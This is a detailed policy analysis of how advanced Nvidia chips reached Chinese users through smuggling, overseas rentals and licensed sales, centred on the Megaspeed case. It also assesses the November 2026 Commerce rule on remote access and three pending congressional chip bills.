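A diversion usually begins with an order that looks ordinary. A company in Southeast Asia buys servers from a manufacturer that installed Nvidia's chips in them, and names its own data center as the destination. Once the servers arrive, the company or a later buyer ships them to China and conceals what they are or where they are going. By then Nvidia may be two or three sales removed from the chips, so Huang could tell the Senate both that smuggling happens and that his company followed the rules.

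In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren listed several Justice Department cases that allege this kind of scheme. One involves exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In another, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $510 million worth of servers. Warren also cited a Bloomberg report that US officials suspected chips had reached the Chinese technology company Alibaba through OBON, a Thai firm. The case for acting against smuggling therefore doesn't depend on whether Megaspeed is guilty.

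She contrasted these cases with Huang's May 2025 claim, which he no longer makes, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

### Renting chips abroad

In the rental route, a company based outside China buys the servers, installs them in a country such as Malaysia and sells time on them to customers in China. This was often legal until November 2026, when the Commerce Department moved to require licenses for large rentals.

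Serving Chinese customers remotely could still break US rules, even if no chips were sent to China. A New York Times investigation of Megaspeed, published in October 2025 and reprinted as ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), explained that the practice could be unlawful if a company bought the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. Megaspeed's purchases would also have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary.

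Megaspeed's ownership is disputed. Megaspeed split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. Before joining Megaspeed, Alice Huang ran a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. Nvidia's compliance team nevertheless concluded that Megaspeed belonged entirely to a company based outside China, "with no China shareholders." Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden White House, told the Times that Megaspeed raised many red flags and that it was "hard to see a justification for taking that risk."

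### Licensed sales

In the licensed route, BIS approves H200 sales to China case by case. Buyers and sellers have no need to hide these sales, so anyone who objects to them is objecting to a government decision.

John Moolenaar immediately objected to the H200 sales. In December 2025, he asked the Commerce Department for a briefing and warned that the sales endangered an "extraordinary strategic advantage" won in Trump's first term, Roy (2025) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*.

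In March 2026 Warren and the Republican Jim Banks asked Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials and influenced their decision to grant licenses, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). An official who believed no chips were being smuggled might well have been more willing to approve sales, since a license is supposed to control who gets the chips. It is not known whether any official relied on Huang's remarks.

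### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed grew very quickly for a new company. It won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report. (The Wall Street Journal's dates are hard to reconcile with the four days, since they put eight months between the company's new name and its entry into Nvidia's partnership program. Bloomberg may be counting from a different event.)

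The Times traced the purchases through Malaysian import records. In the summer of 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, began receiving large shipments of advanced chips. Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another $1 billion over the next nine. Nvidia's data center sales were about $115 billion that year, so Megaspeed, a little-known company, accounted for nearly 2 percent of them.

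Most of the chips came from Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 for supporting China's military. But legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it was an American company. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

Reuters obtained a fuller record, 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The main story, which AsiaOne carried as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), values them at US$13.3 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars) and describes them as contracts for Nvidia hardware. That description makes the purchases sound larger than they were, because the total also includes deposits, loans, contract amendments, overlapping transactions and building leases,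 according to the companion list, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). One of the leases is an $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia over seven years.

Those leases are mild evidence in Megaspeed's favor. A company that only wanted to pass servers along to China would not need to commit to seven years of Malaysian data center space. But a company could run a real rental business and still divert some of the hardware.

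### Alibaba's part in the purchases

Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, appears in the records more often than any other customer. One entry from March 2025 describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another lists $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amend an agreement that runs until March 2028.

The deposits come to about $3.45 million per system, more than the roughly $3.2 million that Speedmatrix paid for each of the Blackwell racks (cabinets of linked chips) it ordered that July. Renters do not normally put down the full price of what they rent. If Apex was paying enough in advance to cover the hardware, it was taking on much of the financial role of a buyer, although Megaspeed would have owned the machines and owed the deposit back.

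Two other pairs of figures suggest that Megaspeed bought particular machines with Apex in mind:

- Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips. An agreement listed among Apex's covers 2,248 computing modules.
- Speedmatrix ordered 249 racks of the GB300, a Blackwell model. A $1.1 billion agreement, also listed among Apex's, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Dividing that by 249 gives exactly 180 petaflops per rack, Nvidia's rated speed for a GB300 rack at a precision commonly used in training.

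These matches are unlikely to be coincidences, but they are inferred from the figures and are not a Reuters finding. Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed's suppliers fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary licenses. The records do not show any hardware reaching China.

If the inference is right, Apex would have been paying for capacity in Southeast Asia, which supports the argument that Megaspeed was renting out chips rather than smuggling them. It would also matter more whether Megaspeed bought the chips on Alibaba's behalf. The US government blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed on November 23, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang, over the risk that advanced hardware would reach unauthorized users. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

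### How many chips that is

The Reuters list gives prices and numbers of servers but not of chips. Servers built around the H100 or H200 usually hold eight chips each, and a GB300 rack holds 72. On those assumptions, the largest hardware orders work out as follows:

| Order | Price | Assumed chips per unit | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 8 | 18,896 | $30,600 |
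| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8 | 8,704 | $30,400 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 8 | 17,984 | $30,400 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 8 | 6,544 | $30,400 |
| 249 GB300 racks | $804 million | 72 | 17,928 | $44,800 |
| Total | $2.39 billion | | 70,056 | $34,200 |

The prices cover whole servers, not just the chips. The table leaves out a few smaller entries, such as 200 servers that one Megaspeed company sold to another and 166 units with the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

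The Times' figure of nearly $2 billion gives a similar answer. At $30,500 per chip, the average for the H100 and H200 servers, $2 billion buys about 66,000 chips. It would buy 80,000 at $25,000 each, or 50,000 at $40,000. The two estimates overlap but do not cover exactly the same purchases, because the Blackwell order dates from July 2025, around the end of the period the Times described. A reasonable estimate is that Megaspeed ordered between 50,000 and 80,000 advanced chips, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed how many arrived.

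Dividing the headline total of $13.3 billion by the same price would greatly overstate the number of chips, at more than 430,000. The total includes leases and loans as well as hardware, and it counts some machines twice, once when Speedmatrix bought them and again when Apex paid to use them.

### What inspectors found

US workers found Megaspeed's orders of Nvidia products still in their boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia, according to a photo caption in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). The chips could have been meant for somewhere else, since boxed servers are easy to ship and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to switch them on. But the site may also have been unfinished. The photograph shows construction workers there, and servers often arrive before a new data center has the power to run them.

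BIS has not published what its agents found when they checked on Megaspeed's chips in June 2025. After one of Nvidia's own visits, in October 2025, a company spokesman told the Times that employees had "found no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud."

But a year later, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia was therefore publicly vouching for a customer it had already decided not to supply. It may have listed Megaspeed as a precaution while the government investigated, but if so, its reassurance should have mentioned the listing.

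Speedmatrix ordered $804 million worth of Blackwell racks from Aivres in July 2025, the month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Aivres filled the order, chips kept reaching a customer on Nvidia's "no sell" list.

The most direct evidence of chips in China comes from Shanghai. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), another Bloomberg report, describes loan documents for equipment at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data center tied to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. One Chinese firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a $14 million loan and gave the rack's serial number. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it borrowed money in late 2025. Huang once argued that Blackwell racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

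The documents are good evidence that Blackwell hardware got into China, because a lender has reason to check its collateral and investigators can trace a serial number. They are weaker evidence of who sent it. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Speedmatrix, however, ordered its racks of that model from Aivres. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation." The rack may have reached Shanghai without passing through Megaspeed.

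Malaysia's inquiry into SpeedMatrix could help settle the matter because customs officers are checking whether anyone re-exported the company's chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could be persuasive if the lawyers matched every chip's serial number against the purchase records and let BIS repeat the check. A total alone would prove much less, because it would not show whether someone had replaced missing chips.

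### The stalled Commerce inquiry

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. According to the joint statement, the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. But Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators on December 2 that US authorities had already asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

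Megaspeed bought roughly half of its $2 billion in Nvidia hardware between the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2025, and some of those purchases probably came after the government first asked Nvidia about Megaspeed. A request for records is not an accusation, but BIS guidance warns exporters that officials may treat them as having known about a violation if they go ahead despite red flags they cannot explain. Congress could reasonably ask Teter what Nvidia did between the first request and the "no sell" listing.

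The episode that has drawn the most attention came in August 2025. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of the Times' reporting, Teter emailed BIS officials about the case and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the bureau, had given Nvidia permission to reach out. The staff declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book." This account comes from an unnamed Commerce official.

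*U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (YAC News, 2026) reports that, after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, the investigators were told to clear any contact with the company through him. YAC is a small outlet, and it notes that Commerce has not said who gave the order. Such a rule could protect investigators from a company's lawyers, but it could also slow them down, because they would need a political appointee's approval to ask Nvidia a question.

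Commerce investigators were months into the case when their work came to "a sudden halt" late in 2025, according to the Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Unnamed sources told the Times that the Justice Department had asked Commerce to pause because Justice was running its own criminal inquiry. The joint statement confirms that Justice took the lead after the June inspection but does not mention a pause, Teter or Kessler.

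Headlines about the halt, including that of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, suggest that the lawyer's intervention caused it. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits a more routine one. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside so that its interviews do not disrupt a criminal case, and a transfer to criminal prosecutors would be a strange way to help a company worried about an investigation. BIS staff also refused Teter the meeting he wanted. Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). To show that the contacts did, investigators would need evidence that Kessler or someone above him sought the transfer, or that the Justice Department asked for the case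 at Commerce's prompting.

In its public reply, Commerce repeated Kessler's phrase. A spokesperson said the department had acted "strictly by the book" and had been "aggressively enforcing its rules." In the joint statement, the two departments added that under Trump prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Those charges are a fair answer to the claim that the administration ignores smuggling in general, but they don't explain what happened in this case.

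Commerce drew criticism for taking so long to blacklist Megaspeed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of delaying restrictions despite warnings from other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made a similar complaint and said that "Commerce has the pen." Trump, while defending Lutnick, also said "he might have delayed it."

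The criminal case is a poor excuse for the delay. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, while the Justice Department was still investigating, so it could presumably have done the same a year earlier. Prosecutors may have asked Commerce to wait so as not to alert the company, but Megaspeed had known since the June 2025 inspection that investigators were interested in it.

Singaporean officials also complain that they received "limited information or assistance" when they asked the United States in September 2025 for help with their own investigation. The case was changing hands in Washington at about that time, which might explain the poor response.

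### Comparing the size of the three routes

No public source measures all three routes in the same way. The best available figures come from different years and from people with different interests:

| Route | Available figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | "Perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips, by experts' estimates that the Times reported in October 2025 | Nobody can count shipments that smugglers conceal |
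| Rented | No total. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia | Covers one Chinese customer |
| Licensed | Nearly a million chips, according to Warren | Depends on the period and on which chips she counted |

If all of Apex's advance payments were on the same terms as its largest deposits, about $3.45 million for a 72-chip rack, the $4.2 billion would have secured roughly 88,000 Blackwell chips. That estimate covers one customer, and other Chinese companies also rent abroad, so the rental route as a whole could plausibly be as large as the smuggling route.

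The prosecutions give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. If the allegations are true and the chips sold at a typical price of $30,500 each, the $160 million and $510 million cases together involved about 22,000 chips. Warren also cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally after Trump tightened the controls. That would be about 33,000 more, perhaps with some overlap. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands assumes that investigators catch only a small part of the trade, which is likely but unproven.

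The largest claim came from Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall. It alleged in May 2026 that China still accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries combined. A fifth of even the $115 billion that Nvidia's data center business took in a year earlier would be $23 billion, or roughly 750,000 chips. Culper's figure is not a reliable estimate of smuggling, because the firm has a financial interest in the claim and the figure includes rentals that may have been lawful.

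Warren's figure of a million chips also seems to conflict with Huang's statement in April 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero," and with Beijing's efforts to discourage large purchases of the H200. Warren and Huang could both be right if she was counting earlier sales of weaker chips such as the H20, or sales made after April. The type of chip matters because an H20's rated speed in training is only about 15 percent of an H100's. A million H20s would have the raw speed of around 150,000 H100s, while 88,000 rented Blackwell chips would have the speed of more than 200,000. Rentals by a single Chinese company could therefore provide more computing power than years of licensed sales.

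### Which views the routes support

Smuggling gives lawmakers who want tighter enforcement their best evidence, and mandatory location tracking could catch cases like the Shanghai rack. The smuggling is also the hardest part of the story for Chinese state media to dismiss as a witch hunt, because some of the evidence is in loan filings made in China.

Rentals support Michael Parekh's argument that the government left a gap open and should not blame companies for using it, but they also support the case of the senators who want the gap closed. The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about whether a Chinese company should be able to train models on American chips in Malaysia. Michael McFaul's idea of selective decoupling is also an argument against large rentals of this kind.

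Licensed sales support the Democrats' view that the administration is responsible, because officials approved each sale. The slow handling of Megaspeed also supports this view. Neither shows that Alice Huang influenced anyone, and Huang's defenders can point out that Nvidia didn't need a spy to sell chips the government had approved for sale.

The Megaspeed case could still prove to be an export violation, even though the servers stayed in Malaysia, if prosecutors show that Megaspeed bought them on Alibaba's behalf or was really a Chinese company. Congress would then have less reason to think that the old rules were too weak and more reason to ask why nobody enforced them.

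## What the new rule and bills would change, and whether they would work

The US government began changing the rules before anyone had settled whether the old ones were too weak or officials had failed to enforce them. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, and Congress is close to adding three bills to the annual defense bill. Together, these measures affect chip rentals, smuggling, licensed sales and the machines China needs to make its own chips.

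### Renting chips under the November rule

Until November, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. But BIS did control who could own the chips. In May, it reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they needed a license to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was located. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, therefore needed a license to put Nvidia's best chips in its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

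The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes most of that gap without redefining rental as an export. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will give a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. If a data center takes on such customers after it already has the chips, its owner or operator needs a license too. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. (Readers who search the text for "AI" will find little, because a presidential order requires BIS to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead.)

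"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is at most about 300 of Blackwell's GB300 chips, or four racks. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 of those racks in July 2025, about 60 times the limit.

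Small commercial customers would stay well below the threshold, while a laboratory training a competitive model would exceed it. McFaul's selective decoupling would draw a similar line. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist who studies Asia, thinks the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), she estimates that 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. Her upper bound is 63 percent, which assumes that every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

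The rule has at least two weak points. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online store displays or the next video on a social media app. Those systems can run on the same chips that train language models, so ByteDance could truthfully tell a data center that it needs thousands of chips for recommendations and then use some of them for other work at night. BIS would have to find a way to detect this.

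The other weakness is that the threshold applies only to a single data center, or to several that are linked and share work. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without triggering it. Those chips would be of limited use for training one large model, because training requires them to exchange results constantly. They would work well for running a finished model, though, since each site can answer different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict the training of models more than their everyday use.

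The rule does make it harder for exporters to plead ignorance. If a foreign data center cannot or will not disclose who owns it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Huang repeatedly told the Senate what he and Nvidia had believed about their customers. An exporter that has not found out who owns a data center will have trouble relying on such beliefs under the new rule.

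### Shipments to five countries

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

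The exclusion does not apply to the rental restriction. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but it still needs one if the chips will provide a large amount of computing power to Alibaba.

Megaspeed would have needed a license on both grounds, because it is a Singapore company and it rented to Chinese customers. BIS could have questioned the purchases before the servers left the factory instead of months afterward. However, licensing depends on accurate answers and on the officials who check them. Smugglers can also move to a sixth country, though BIS can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and blacklisting against places and companies that help people evade the rule.

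A less noticed part of the rule affects Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and want a foreign manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. It gives designers in the restricted countries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not meant for AI data centers. More of them may have to turn to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and ordered BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had just publicly criticized Commerce over Megaspeed, so his department may have stopped waiting for Commerce to act. But BIS will still decide on the licenses, and critics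 who blame Commerce for the Megaspeed delay have little reason to expect it to decide differently because others wrote the rule.

### When each part applies

Early reports gave conflicting dates. The rule took effect when the government published it in the Federal Register. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 16, had reported that it took effect immediately, three days earlier. The rule gives data centers that were already serving Chinese customers 90 days to get licenses, but it doesn't give that period to sellers in general. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had the 90 days.

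| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | BIS releases the text (its press release is dated November 15) |
| November 19, 2026 | The license requirements take effect |
| About December 19, 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| About February 17, 2027 | Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies need a license to continue |

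BIS skipped the usual step of asking for comments before a rule takes effect, so companies are objecting to a rule they already have to follow, though officials could still change it. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals were legal. Those assertions could matter to anyone facing an investigation over such rentals, because Wiley reads the old opinions as permitting remote access.

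### The three bills

Reports agree on two of the bills headed for the NDAA, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, but differ in how they describe the third, the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report from July 15, named all three, as did Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on December 4.

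The confusion probably comes from a fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act. The House has passed it, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, leads a Senate version with another Republican and two Democrats, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Faisal reports that language McCormick supports on rented chips is now part of the AI Overwatch Act, so a report that lists remote access among the bills' aims may not be referring to a separate bill.

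| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; addresses remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Directs Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China; gives allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line |

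The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first, although it sounds like the toughest of the three. Trump already refuses to allow Blackwell sales, and Nvidia says it no longer ships the H200 to China. The bill would not ban the H200. Its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, describes it as writing Trump's existing policy into law, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

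That policy dates from January, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped BIS's presumption against certain chip sales to China. The conditions published in the Federal Register require buyers to screen their own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Under Banks's bill, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that sales of less advanced chips do not reduce American supply, break the rules on end users or help unauthorized parties gain remote access. The bill would also bar Commerce from giving blanket approval.

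The bill's main value is therefore that it would stop Trump from changing his mind again for a year and a half. He considered allowing Blackwell sales in 2025. If he signs the bill in late December, the minimum period will end around June 2028, while he is still in office. By then Blackwell may be two generations old, and Nvidia could make the same case for selling it that it made for the H200.

The 30-day review would give Congress less power than it seems to. If lawmakers need a joint resolution to block a license, as they do for arms sales, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Still, the administration would have to defend each sale publicly before the chips shipped, which it did not have to do in 2025.

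The Match Act may affect China more than the other two bills would. It targets machines made by Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML, whose equipment prints circuit patterns on silicon. Chinese factories already own many such machines, which need regular maintenance and parts. An earlier draft would have banned servicing restricted machines, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for US permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has an economic reason to resist the bill.

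### What the scandal changed

All three bills were on their way into the Senate's defense bill by July 15, more than three months before the first spy story. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of them with bipartisan support. In September, while Nvidia and AMD were lobbying against the chip provisions, Elizabeth Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table, as Mills reported. She, Charles Schumer and Andy Kim also held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

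The scandal seems to have improved the bills' chances. Lawmakers and advocates said so within two weeks, in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). In 2025 the Senate passed Banks's Gain AI Act as part of that year's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators took it out. This year's measures were in a similar position and Nvidia opposed them too, but leaders of both chambers agreed to keep them.

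That comparison doesn't prove the scandal caused the change, because the House committee's support was already in place and Democrats won the midterms in between. But Huang's position seems to have shifted too. At the December 3 hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists" to fight his earlier bill, and asked whether Huang now supported it.

The bills' contents have changed less, becoming stricter in some ways and weaker in others. The list of provisions Banks published in July does not include the 30-day review or the restrictions on rented chips. Negotiators may have added them later, or Banks may have left them out of his list. The change to the servicing rules weakened the Match Act.

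On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing, Tim Scott indicated for the first time that he supported the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. His approval was the last one the negotiators needed. As of December 4, the final text was due within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 to 212. It also arranged to send the Senate a disputed voter eligibility bill together with the defense bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. An unrelated fight could therefore delay the chip measures. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and the final compromise usually wins more votes than the first House version.

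Trump's position is harder to establish. His White House helped defeat the Gain AI Act, but his administration has since issued its own restrictions on rented chips. When reporters asked him on November 16 about the dispute between Treasury and Commerce, he said he could understand "both sides of it." Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign because he wants the defense bill's money, including funds for the war in Iran, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, makes an informed guess that the odds of at least a couple of the measures passing are as high as 65 percent.

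### Whether Nvidia can tell where a chip is

The Chip Security Act depends on checks that the industry has said may not be feasible. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer sends the chip a message that can only be answered with a secret key stored in the chip's hardware, then measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 200 kilometers, which would fit a data center in southern Malaysia. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least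 about 38 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

This shows which country or region a chip is in, but not its street address. It also fails if someone can copy the secret key into another device and leave that device in Malaysia. Chips without such a key would need another kind of check. Owners could disconnect a chip from the internet, but a chip that stops responding would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

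Nvidia's actions make the feasibility objection less convincing. According to Faisal, the company announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The requirement suggests that Nvidia thinks the software can work. But it may not stop customers who try to deceive it, which is harder than helping honest customers keep records.

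As Faisal describes it, the bill also gives Commerce the simpler option of requiring inventory monitoring instead of location tracking. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers in a data center with sales records, which needs no new technology. This would take more people, and they would have to visit often enough that a company could not sell its servers the day after an inspection.

Location checks would be most useful against smuggling. They would have flagged the Blackwell rack that a Chinese firm in Shanghai pledged as collateral, provided the rack was connected and its owner had not tampered with it. They would not stop rentals, because a rented chip stays where the seller said it would be.

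### How much computing power Chinese companies could lose

The November rule is already causing trouble for Chinese AI companies. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, told investors on November 18 that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay its next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Alibaba warned that its expansion abroad could suffer. These statements are good evidence that rented chips mattered, because executives are usually reluctant to tell investors about delays. They are weaker evidence of how large the delays will be, because a company that expects a disappointing model may want to blame US policy.

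The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total supply in 2026 and could reach about a third by the end of 2027. Garcia Herrero says about two-thirds of these overseas rentals are in Southeast Asia, so the region would provide roughly 15 percent of China's total.

By those figures, Chinese companies would keep more than three-quarters of their computing power even if every overseas rental ended. The actual loss would be smaller, because some rentals will continue under licenses, under the exemption or below the threshold. However, the rented share probably includes many of the best chips available to Chinese companies, so losing it would disproportionately hurt the training of new models.

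Banks reacted before BIS had published any license decisions. By late November, four loans to Asian data center companies, totaling $7.8 billion, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest, for $6.6 billion, would pay for Malaysian facilities that ByteDance uses. Nobody had reported a canceled loan. The delays show that lenders take the rule seriously, and some bankers expect similar deals to slow by six to twelve months. But the delays affect future construction, and a data center that loses ByteDance may find an American tenant.

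### Whether Huawei can replace the chips

Huang and his supporters argue that restrictions push Chinese customers to Huawei. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, partly agreed in November. He said all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the long run and that the industry was progressing quickly.

For now, Chinese chips are weak substitutes for Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a chip from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. On those figures, a company would need 2.2 to 4 Chinese chips to match one H100. Alibaba's advance payments for computing power in Southeast Asia could have secured about 88,000 Blackwell chips, equal to more than 200,000 H100s. Matching that computing power would take 440,000 to 800,000 Chinese chips, which would also use more electricity and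 be difficult to connect in such numbers.

Such a comparison shows how far behind an individual Chinese chip is, but not how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei doesn't publish its output, and without that number nobody can say how soon domestic chips could fill the gap. Garcia Herrero thinks SMIC's factories are the bottleneck, because AI companies have to compete with phone and car makers for production capacity there.

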